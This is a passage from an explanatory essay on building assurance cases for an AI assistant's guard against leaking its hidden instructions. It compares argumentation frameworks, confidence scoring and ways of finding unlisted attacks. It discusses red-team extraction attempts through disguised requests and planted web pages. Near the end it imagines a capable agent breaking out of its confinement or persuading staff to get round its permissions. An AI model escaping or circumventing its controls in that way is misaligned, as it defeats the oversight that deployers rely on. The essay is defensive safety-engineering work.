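How far G3's defeat spreads towards G1 depends on which other marks people have made. Only one rule passes a goal's invalidity upwards, and it applies only when an element has both a valid and an invalid support. Suppose a reviewer has marked G2 as valid. S1 then has a valid support in G2 and an invalid one in G3, so S1 becomes not valid. The rule does not apply to G1, because S1 is its only support. If another counterclaim had defeated G2 before anyone marked it as valid, S1 would have no valid support and the rule would not apply to it either, so the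 worse argument would produce fewer warnings.

The result changes again if someone marked every element as valid before the challenge. The documentation does not limit an element to one value, so G3 could be recorded as both valid and not valid and fill both roles in the rule. The invalidity would then spread to S1 and on to G1, which is arguably the right result but comes from contradictory data.

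A defeated assumption has a more direct effect. If somebody defeats A1, a separate rule immediately marks G1 as not valid.

Once OntoGSN has marked G3 as defeated, defeating CG1 does not restore G3, because no rule checks whether a challenger is itself defeated. Adding such a check would be difficult because rules in SWRL, OntoGSN's rule language, can add conclusions but not withdraw them. *A Non-Monotonic Expressiveness Extension on the Semantic Web Rule Language* notes that SWRL lacks support for negative expressions, missing values and priorities between rules, and proposes additions to address this.

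If the company deleted all the conclusions and ran the rules again, it would get the same result, because the log is still true and CG1 still challenges G3. To restore G3, the company would have to remove the challenge or record something false about it. Either would damage the history that the counterclaims are supposed to preserve.

The formulas in the documentation are a better guide to the rules than the English descriptions beside them, because in six consecutive entries, from "Inferential Relation" to "Tri-Goal Conflict", the description belongs to the next entry. For example, the description under "Top Goal Flag" is of a loop of three, while the formula identifies goals that are not top goals.

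### Dung's abstract argumentation

In 1995 the computer scientist Phan Minh Dung published a theory that deals directly with challenges to challenges. It ignores the content of arguments and considers only which arguments attack which others. An argumentation framework is a pair (A, R), where A is a set of arguments and R ⊆ A × A is the set of attacks. If (a, b) is in R, then a attacks b. The framework can be drawn as a graph with an arrow for each attack.

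For the dispute about the filter,

A = {G3, CG1, CG2, CG3}

R = {(CG1, G3), (CG2, CG1), (CG3, CG2)}.

A labelling marks each argument as in (accepted), out (rejected) or undecided. Dung's theory allows several kinds. The grounded labelling is the most cautious, and every framework has exactly one. To calculate it:

1. Label an argument "in" if all its attackers are out. An argument without attackers qualifies immediately.
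2. Label an argument "out" if at least one of its attackers is in.
3. Repeat until nothing changes, and label the rest "undecided".

CG3 has no attackers, so it is in. CG2 has an attacker that is in, so it is out. CG1's only attacker is now out, which makes CG1 in, and G3 is therefore out. If the company tests adapted requests and the filter blocks them all, it can remove CG3 and start again:

| Argument | With CG3 | Without CG3 |
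|---|---|---|
| CG3 | In | Not present |
| CG2 | Out | In |
| CG1 | In | Out |
| G3 | Out | In |

G3 recovers because the program recalculates every label from the current attacks. This matches the process in SCSC's worked example, where challenges succeed by default, but not the alternative, where people investigate challenges first.

The rules leave some disputes undecided. Suppose two test reports conflict, and each author claims that the other tested the wrong version of the filter. Each report attacks the other, so neither can be labelled first and both remain undecided. It seems right to leave them that way until somebody checks which version each author tested.

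In a single chain of attacks like this one, adding a counterclaim at the end reverses all the existing labels. The company could therefore change G3's label back to "in" by adding "The updated filter is robust" as an attack on CG3. The calculation would allow this because an argument needs no evidence to be labelled "in". The last counterclaim in a chain therefore most needs human review.

The theory has no support links either. If the company added G1 to the framework, G1 would be in even when G3 is out, because nothing attacks G1. One solution is to treat the reasoning from Sn1 and Sn2 up to G1 as a single argument. CG1 then attacks that argument by attacking one of its steps, and the argument is out, although G1 may still be true.

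Dung's basic model also cannot represent partial evidence. A log counts as the same attack on G3 whether it shows that one disguised request in 1,000 passed the filter or that all of them did. Later versions of the theory add support and weights, but somebody has to choose the weights.

### Logic programs for Assurance 2.0

Bloomfield and colleagues account for support by letting a claim be true, false or unsupported. In Assurance 2.0, a claim is normally true if all the claims and evidence below it are true, and otherwise unsupported. In OntoGSN, by contrast, a goal is false if a solution beneath it is false. If the obfuscation test report turned out to be worthless, OntoGSN would mark G3 as false, but "unsupported" would be a better description because the filter might still work.

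If a defeater is false, it has no effect on the rest of the case. If it is true or unsupported, the claim it disputes becomes unsupported. Bloomfield and colleagues translate these rules into a logic program, a list of facts and if-then statements that a computer can search for a proof. A simplified program for the assistant looks like this:

```
g1   :- g2, g3.
g2   :- sn1.
g3   :- sn2, -cg1.
-cg1 :- cg2.
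cg2  :- csn2, -cg3.
sn1.  sn2.  csn2.
```

The symbol `:-` means "if", a comma means "and", and a minus sign means that the claim is false. The last line records only that the evidence is present, not how good it is. Proving G1 requires proving G3, which requires showing that CG1 is false. CG2 would show this, but only if CG3 is false. The program contains nothing that would prove or disprove CG3, so the search fails and G1 is unsupported. If the company removes CG3, the condition `-cg3` disappears from the line for CG2, and the proof of G1 succeeds.

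The minus sign means the developer has to show that each doubt is wrong. Logic programs can also use a weaker negation, which only requires that nobody has proved the doubt. With this weaker negation, CG3 would have no effect until someone produced evidence for it, so a developer could get a good result by not investigating.

The line `-cg1 :- cg2` is valid only if the company marks CG2 as an "exact" defeater, meaning that it states the opposite of CG1. An ordinary defeater only casts doubt on its target. Without the mark, CG2 would make CG1 unsupported instead of false, and because an unsupported defeater still blocks G3, G3 would stay blocked even after a successful retest. The mark also has a drawback, because the program then ignores the evidence beneath CG1, including the red-team log.

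The three approaches give these results for G3, if the company marks all the counterclaims in OntoGSN as true and developed:

| Counterclaims present | OntoGSN | Grounded labelling | Assurance 2.0, with CG2 exact |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Not defeated | In | True |
| CG1 | Defeated | Out | Unsupported |
| CG1 and CG2 | Defeated | In | True |
| CG1, CG2 and CG3 | Defeated | Out | Unsupported |

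Assurance 2.0 seems the most useful of the three for the company, because its rules also settle what happens to G1.

*Automating Semantic Analysis of System Assurance Cases using Goal-directed ASP* (Murugesan, Wong and colleagues, 2024) describes software that applies this approach. It exports an assurance case to a logic-programming system called s(CASP) and checks whether the top claim follows. If it does not, the software runs the opposite query and lists the unresolved defeaters that block the claim. This would help in a case with hundreds of elements, where a reader could easily overlook CG3.

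The program also checks some of what the statements mean. Authors break each statement into an object, a property and an environment. In a case about the open-source drone software ArduCopter, the object is the software, the property is "fit for purpose" and the environment is the intended one. Murugesan and colleagues can then write rules that forbid contradictions, such as a system having both "no vulnerabilities" and "residual security risks". They also require every assessment of the drone to be complete, and the program reported that the security assessment lacked this property.

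The company could use the same method to detect its outdated test. If it recorded the filter version as part of the environment, a rule could report that Sn2 concerns the old filter and G3 the new one. Somebody would have to write that rule and enter the versions correctly. The program would accept a careless security assessment labelled "complete" as readily as a thorough one. Murugesan and colleagues report positive feedback from authors and evaluators in aviation and nuclear power, but give no measurements of how many faults the checks find or miss.

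### What current tools do with challenges

Murugesan and colleagues used an extension of ASCE, the assurance case editor made by Adelard. Adelard advertises full support for version 3 of GSN and its extensions, and Bloomfield and colleagues confirm that the commercial version can represent the dialectic extension. However, a tool that can draw a challenge cannot necessarily calculate its effects. When Bloomfield and colleagues published their rules in 2024, their own extension of ASCE could not yet assess claims as false, so it could not have carried out the full calculation for CG1 and CG2.

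In the free program gsn2x, the author decides whether an element is defeated and writes `defeated: true` next to it to get a cross. This can go wrong, as in one example in *Dialectic Extension*, where the goal G5 and the solution Sn3 each have one challenger and both challengers are marked as defeated. Sn3 no longer has a cross, but G5 still does. A reader cannot tell whether the author had a reason for this or forgot to update the file. The program's documentation is also inconsistent, since *Standard support* still lists the dialectic extension as "not planned".

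AdvoCATE, from NASA's Ames Research Center, supports GSN and can draw on ontologies for particular fields. Socrates, from Critical Systems Labs, is another assurance case tool. Both organisations gave Bueno Momčilović access to their software. The OntoGSN paper criticises ASCE and AdvoCATE because their source code is closed and it is unclear what their automatic checks cover. OntoGSN is more open, so outsiders can find the faults in its rules.

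A company choosing a tool can test it by drawing the chain from CG1 to CG3, noting the status of G3 and G1, then deleting CG3 and checking whether either status changes. If neither does, the tool only draws the crosses and does not update them, so somebody will have to review each one by hand whenever a counterclaim is added or answered.

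## How much confidence the finished argument justifies

The company's diagram can pass every formal check and still depend on 300 attack attempts that a program marked as failed. Someone has to decide whether that evidence is good enough for a release. Rushby finds no satisfactory or generally agreed way to assess an inductive argument, so developers have to choose among several imperfect methods.

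### Assurance claim points

An assurance claim point (ACP) is a small solid square, with its own identifier, that refers to a separate argument for trusting the link or element it marks. According to SCSC, an author can put one on a SupportedBy or InContextOf link, or on a solution, context, assumption or justification. It cannot go on a goal, presumably because the argument beneath a goal should already give reasons to believe it.

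"The filter blocks obfuscated requests" is a reason to think that the instructions stay hidden, while "Two people checked the marking" is only a reason to trust a test. Rushby calls the second kind confidence claims, and finds some in DO-178C, the aviation software guideline. Its section on reviewing high-level requirements includes objectives for checking that these match the requirements of the whole system, and five others, one of which is that the high-level requirements are verifiable. Being verifiable does not show that they match the system requirements, but it makes it more likely that engineers could check the match properly.

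The company attaches ACP1 to Sn2, with this argument behind it:

| Element | Text | Support |
|---|---|---|
| ACP1.G1, goal | The obfuscation test report accurately records what the assistant disclosed | ACP1.G2 and ACP1.G3 |
| ACP1.G2, goal | The report includes every attempt that the testers made | Server log for the test account |
| ACP1.G3, goal | The marking caught disclosures in any wording | Second marking of all 300 responses, by two people |

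Even an accurate report may not support G3, so the company needs ACP2 on the link from G3 to Sn2, with an argument that the report is a good reason to believe G3. That argument would have to address the filter update and the fact that the testers measured disclosure, while G3 is about blocking. Trying honestly to make it would probably persuade the company to run a new test.

A square doesn't show how good the argument behind it is, and that argument may be thin or missing. Even a small argument can have many squares. In SCSC's insulin pump example, one goal, one strategy and four items of context have nine claim points between them. Each confidence argument also has its own evidence, such as the server log, which somebody could doubt too. The author has to stop at some point, so it makes sense to start with the evidence whose failure would do the most damage.

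### Scoring four doubts

In eliminative argumentation, confidence is a count of the doubts that the author has removed. An author who has identified four doubts and removed three writes 3|4. This cannot be reduced like a fraction, because 3|4 leaves one doubt and 30|40 leaves ten.

Probabilistic methods instead ask how likely each doubt is to be right. Suppose the company has reworded G3 as "Obfuscated requests do not lead to disclosure", to match what the testers measured, and has rerun the test. Reviewers raise four doubts, and the company can afford only some of the work needed to answer them. Plan A deals with the three cheap doubts. Plan B spends most of the money on adaptive testing. The figures are invented, and give the probability that each doubt is right once the work is done:

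| Doubt | Plan A | Plan B |
|---|---|---|
| The marking missed paraphrases | Answered, 0.02 | Open, 0.05 |
| The report omits some attempts | Answered, 0.02 | Open, 0.05 |
| The testers used the wrong configuration | Answered, 0.02 | Answered, 0.02 |
| Adapted requests lead to disclosure | Open, 0.60 | Answered, 0.10 |

By the count, Plan A is better, with 3|4 against 2|4. If the doubts are independent, the probability that none of them is right is

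Plan A: 0.98 × 0.98 × 0.98 × 0.40 ≈ 0.38

Plan B: 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.98 × 0.90 ≈ 0.80.

Plan B is now far ahead, and whether the doubts are independent hardly matters. In either case, the probability that all of them are wrong is at least 1 minus the sum of their probabilities and at most 1 minus the largest. That gives 0.34 to 0.40 for Plan A and 0.78 to 0.90 for Plan B. The 0.60 matters much more, and it is a guess. A reviewer who put it below about 0.15 would prefer Plan A.

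These results do not give the probability that G3 is true. If the marking missed paraphrases, the testers might still have caused no disclosures, but the company would no longer be justified in saying so.

A Bayesian network can represent related doubts, such as when the same marking program produced both test reports. The author draws how the claims affect each other and fills in a table of conditional probabilities for each claim. A claim that depends on four yes-or-no claims needs 16 probabilities, and few companies have the data to estimate even one.

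Belief functions, also called Dempster-Shafer theory, separate disbelief from ignorance. For the adapted requests in Plan A, a reviewer might assign 0.2 to the doubt being right, nothing to its being wrong, and leave 0.8 uncommitted because nobody has tested it. If the three answered doubts each get 0.98 for being wrong and 0.02 uncommitted, the belief that all four are wrong is

0.98 × 0.98 × 0.98 × 0 = 0.

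The plausibility, which includes the uncommitted part, is 1 × 1 × 1 × 0.8 = 0.8. An interval from 0 to 0.8 is less convenient than 0.38, but a manager can see from it that the main problem is a missing test.

Under Assurance 2.0, neither plan is good enough yet, because each leaves open a doubt that nobody has justified as a residual risk. Bloomfield and colleagues aim for "indefeasible confidence", meaning confidence both that the claim is true and that no overlooked or unresolved doubt could change that judgement. The company could try to justify accepting the two small doubts under Plan B, but under Plan A it would have to argue that a 60 per cent chance of a working attack is insignificant.

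### How the scores can mislead

A count depends on how the author divides up the doubts. If the company splits "Adapted requests lead to disclosure" into five kinds of disguise, Plan A falls from 3|4 to 3|8. If it splits the doubt about marking into three languages instead, Plan A rises to 5|6. The assistant hasn't changed in either case. It is reasonable to use the count to track progress within one argument, where going from 3|4 to 4|4 does mean something, but not to compare two products or set a rule such as "release at 90 per cent".

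A company can also raise the count by adding objections that it knows how to answer. It might add "The filter was switched off during the test", "The testers used the wrong product" and four more like them, and move from 3|4 to 9|10 without learning anything about adapted requests. This is one form of the "defeater hacking" that Gohar and colleagues warn about. If probabilities are multiplied, a company can instead get a better score by leaving doubts out, because each added doubt lowers the result or leaves it unchanged. Adding easy objections doesn't help under Assurance 2.0, because the hard doubt still blocks the claim, but the company can be tempted to relabel it as a residual risk.

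The best protection against these problems is to have someone outside the development team list the doubts and rank their severity before the answers are available. That person should also have to approve any residual risk.

More elaborate calculations have their own problems. In 2017, Patrick Graydon and Michael Holloway of NASA examined 12 proposed methods for quantifying confidence, mostly based on Bayesian networks or belief functions. By varying the inventors' own examples, they found that the methods could give implausible results. They concluded that such methods need further validation before anyone recommends using them to help decide whether to put a critical system into use.

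Dempster's rule for combining evidence can make an explanation certain even when every reviewer thinks it very unlikely, as an example by the computer scientist Lotfi Zadeh shows. In a version adapted to the assistant, two reviewers are investigating a leak. One is 99 per cent sure that a disguised request caused it, the other is 99 per cent sure that a planted web page did, and each gives the remaining 1 per cent to a stolen configuration file. The rule discards the conflicting parts and rescales what remains. The stolen file is the only explanation that both reviewers allow, so the rule gives it 100 per cent.

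A sensible analyst would notice such a severe conflict and not apply the rule when the result is obviously absurd, but a figure that is wrong by a factor of three would look normal. Rushby is more optimistic about probabilistic methods than the NASA report on which he based his own. Probabilistic methods do seem useful for finding the doubt that matters most. In the comparison of Plans A and B, nearly everything depends on the adapted requests, and this remains true if the 0.60 is really 0.40.

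*Confidence in Dynamic Assurance Cases* (Diemert, 2026) lists further weaknesses of quantitative methods, including subjectivity and an inability to account for defeaters. Diemert's alternative, Certus, lets reviewers use expressions such as "very high belief". It represents these as fuzzy sets, in which a value can partly belong to a category, and propagates them through the argument, including its defeaters. This avoids false precision, although two reviewers may still mean different things by "very high". Diemert evaluates Certus through a case study and analyses of properties such as stability and sensitivity, but a method could have these properties and still lead to bad release decisions. However, his process sets the criteria for deployment before the challenges and evidence are assessed, which makes it harder to choose a threshold that the system has already met.

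### Attacks that nobody has listed

A reviewer can find unresolved doubts in the diagram only if someone recorded them, so even a long list of counterclaims does not rule out other attacks. Rushby describes the general problem as exploring potentially infinite spaces with finite resources. The problem is worse for attacks than for accidents because attackers look for whatever the defender has missed.

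*What Do We Actually Mean by AI Safety?*, an essay on a personal website, distinguishes four claims a developer might make after a charity's AI agent leaks no donor records in 10,000 tests: that no leak occurred in the tests, that the model passed the evaluation, that the system will not leak in deployment, and that it cannot leak. The tests alone establish only the first two, and the fourth needs a different kind of argument.

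Rare failures make even the third claim hard to support. Joshua Clymer, quoted in *Should the AI safety community prioritize safety cases*, points out that problems can be too rare to appear in evaluations but common enough to occur in deployment. A failure that occurs once in 100,000 conversations has about a 90 per cent chance of not appearing in 10,000 tests (0.99999^10,000 ≈ 0.905). It would occur about ten times a day in a service with a million daily conversations.

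The company could search for defeaters more systematically. Bloomfield and colleagues compare this search to hazard analysis, in which engineers work methodically through the ways a system could cause harm. The company could make a grid of the 27 combinations of input (typed text, web pages, uploaded files), transformation (none, translation, decoding) and output (an answer, a link, a call to another program). An empty cell would mean that nobody has examined that combination. In Assurance 2.0, a step that divides a claim into cases can have a "sideclaim" that no case is missing. A reviewer could attack that sideclaim by pointing to requests spread over several messages, which the grid leaves out.

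The red team can also estimate what it is still missing. A formula by Alan Turing and the statistician I. J. Good puts the chance that the next success will be of a new kind at roughly

number of kinds seen exactly once / number of successes.

If 40 successful attacks include six kinds that each appeared once, the estimate is 6/40, or 15 per cent. This would be a good reason to keep searching. A much lower figure would be weaker evidence that the search was complete, because the formula assumes the next attacker searches the same way as the red team, and an attacker with a new technique does not.

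Limiting the claim reduces what the search has to cover. The company did this when it specified an attacker with only the chat window and 100 attempts, but it still has to consider whether attackers outside those limits will appear. It could also limit the claim to uses where some failures are tolerable. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) includes such a limit among its four key claims: the system has become good at a debate game used in training, being good at the game means being mostly honest, the system will not become significantly less honest in deployment, and the deployment context tolerates some errors. This argument might suit a research assistant whose work other people check, but it would not suit a system where one dishonest answer could be catastrophic.

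With monitoring, the company can replace the claim that no unknown attack exists with the claim that it would notice one and respond in time. Suppose an unknown attack causes five disclosures a day, the monitor detects each with probability 0.25, and a fix takes two days after detection. The expected number of disclosures is

1/0.25 + 5 × 2 = 14,

where the first term counts the disclosures up to and including the first one detected. Fourteen wrong refunds might be tolerable. For hidden instructions, one disclosure may be enough, because the person who gets them can post them online. Monitoring therefore works best for harm that the company can limit or reverse.

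The company should decide in advance which events will reopen the argument, such as a model update, a public report of a new disguise or a sudden change in the share of requests that the filter blocks. In Diemert's method, belief in a claim can depend on live indicators of this kind, so the assessment changes when the data do. The assessment will not change if an attack affects none of the indicators. When a defeater reveals a flaw, one response that Bloomfield and colleagues mention is to add a monitor that detects and masks a dangerous condition while the system runs.

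The strongest response is a defence that works regardless of the attack. Suppose the assistant needs a password to look up orders. If the password is in the hidden instructions, the company has to defend it against every possible prompt. If a separate program holds the password and returns only the order status, the model never processes it. Provided that nothing else carries information about the password to the model, then for every prompt x and any two passwords s₁ and s₂,

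P(response | x, s₁) = P(response | x, s₂).

No wording of x can extract the password, including wordings nobody has invented. The company still has to show that the password is not in the training data, that the model cannot read the other program's files, and that error messages do not reveal it. But it now has to list the routes by which a password could reach the model instead of the possible attacks. There are far fewer routes, and the company largely controls them.

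Classifiers can have guarantees of this kind too. In randomised smoothing, a program adds random noise to many copies of an image and takes the most common classification. If the noise has standard deviation σ, and the winning class has a probability of at least p > 0.5 under that noise, no change to the image smaller than

R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p)

can alter the result, where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function and R is an ordinary straight-line distance between images. With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.99, R is about 1.16. This covers every attack within that distance and none beyond it. In practice, the developer estimates p by sampling, so the guarantee has a small chance of being wrong.

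The UK Ministry of Defence (MOD) also generally prefers arguments that do not depend on sampling. MOD's *Goal Structuring Notation and Claim Trees* ranks deterministic arguments such as formal proofs first, then probabilistic arguments, then review. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) proposes a research programme for giving AI systems quantitative safety guarantees, using a mathematical model of the world, a specification of what counts as safe, and a verifier that checks the system against both. Such a proof covers unlisted attacks only if the world model includes the means by which they work. The model for the password needs to cover only a few programs and files, but nobody has a model close to good enough for everything that a general assistant might persuade someone to do.

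The company cannot protect G1 the way it protects the password, because the model has to process its hidden instructions to follow them.

### When the environment is hard to define

All these responses assume that the company can say what the assistant is and where it operates. *Safety Cases Have an Agent Foundations Problem* (Long, 2026) questions whether developers can do this for highly capable systems. Long explains that engineers begin by drawing a boundary around the system, usually around the parts that the designer controls. Some risks go unaddressed if the boundary is too small, and the designer has to answer for risks they cannot affect if it is too large.

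Engineers then usually limit the safety claim to an operational design domain, the set of environmental conditions they designed the system for. They also usually concentrate on harm from the intended use and leave out adversarial use. Long argues that applying this framework to advanced AI immediately raises difficult scientific problems. He thinks these are the same problems that people study in agent foundations, a field of theoretical research on what agents and goals are. So it isn't clear to him how to apply safety engineering methods to such systems, or whether they work.

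The difficulty is clear if the chat assistant becomes an agent that can browse the web, spend money and run programs. Designers can restrict a self-driving car to dry motorways in daylight, but the agent's environment is more or less the internet, and the agent changes it by acting. If the agent starts a program on a rented server, it is unclear whether that program is part of the system or part of the environment. Describing the intended use as "helping users with their tasks" barely limits it either.

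Adversarial use is the easier half of the objection to answer, because a security argument starts with a threat model and is mainly about attacks. The best reply about the environment is that developers who cannot describe its limits can enforce some. The company could let the agent visit only listed websites, cap its spending and stop its programs when the conversation ends. Context C1 would then describe permissions that an engineer can inspect. Feakins and colleagues define a safety case relative to a given context, so if the company cannot state the context, it does not yet have a case for releasing the agent, and it is better to discover this before release. Relying on tests alone would not avoid the problem, since the testers would also have to choose which environments to sample.

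That reply works well for a chatbot or an agent that cannot get around its permissions. A more capable agent might find a flaw in the software that confines it, or persuade an employee to do what its permissions forbid. To rule that out, the company would have to make a claim about every method the agent could find. This is the problem of unlisted attacks again, with the company's own model as the attacker. Long's objection stands if the model is better at finding such methods than the people testing it.
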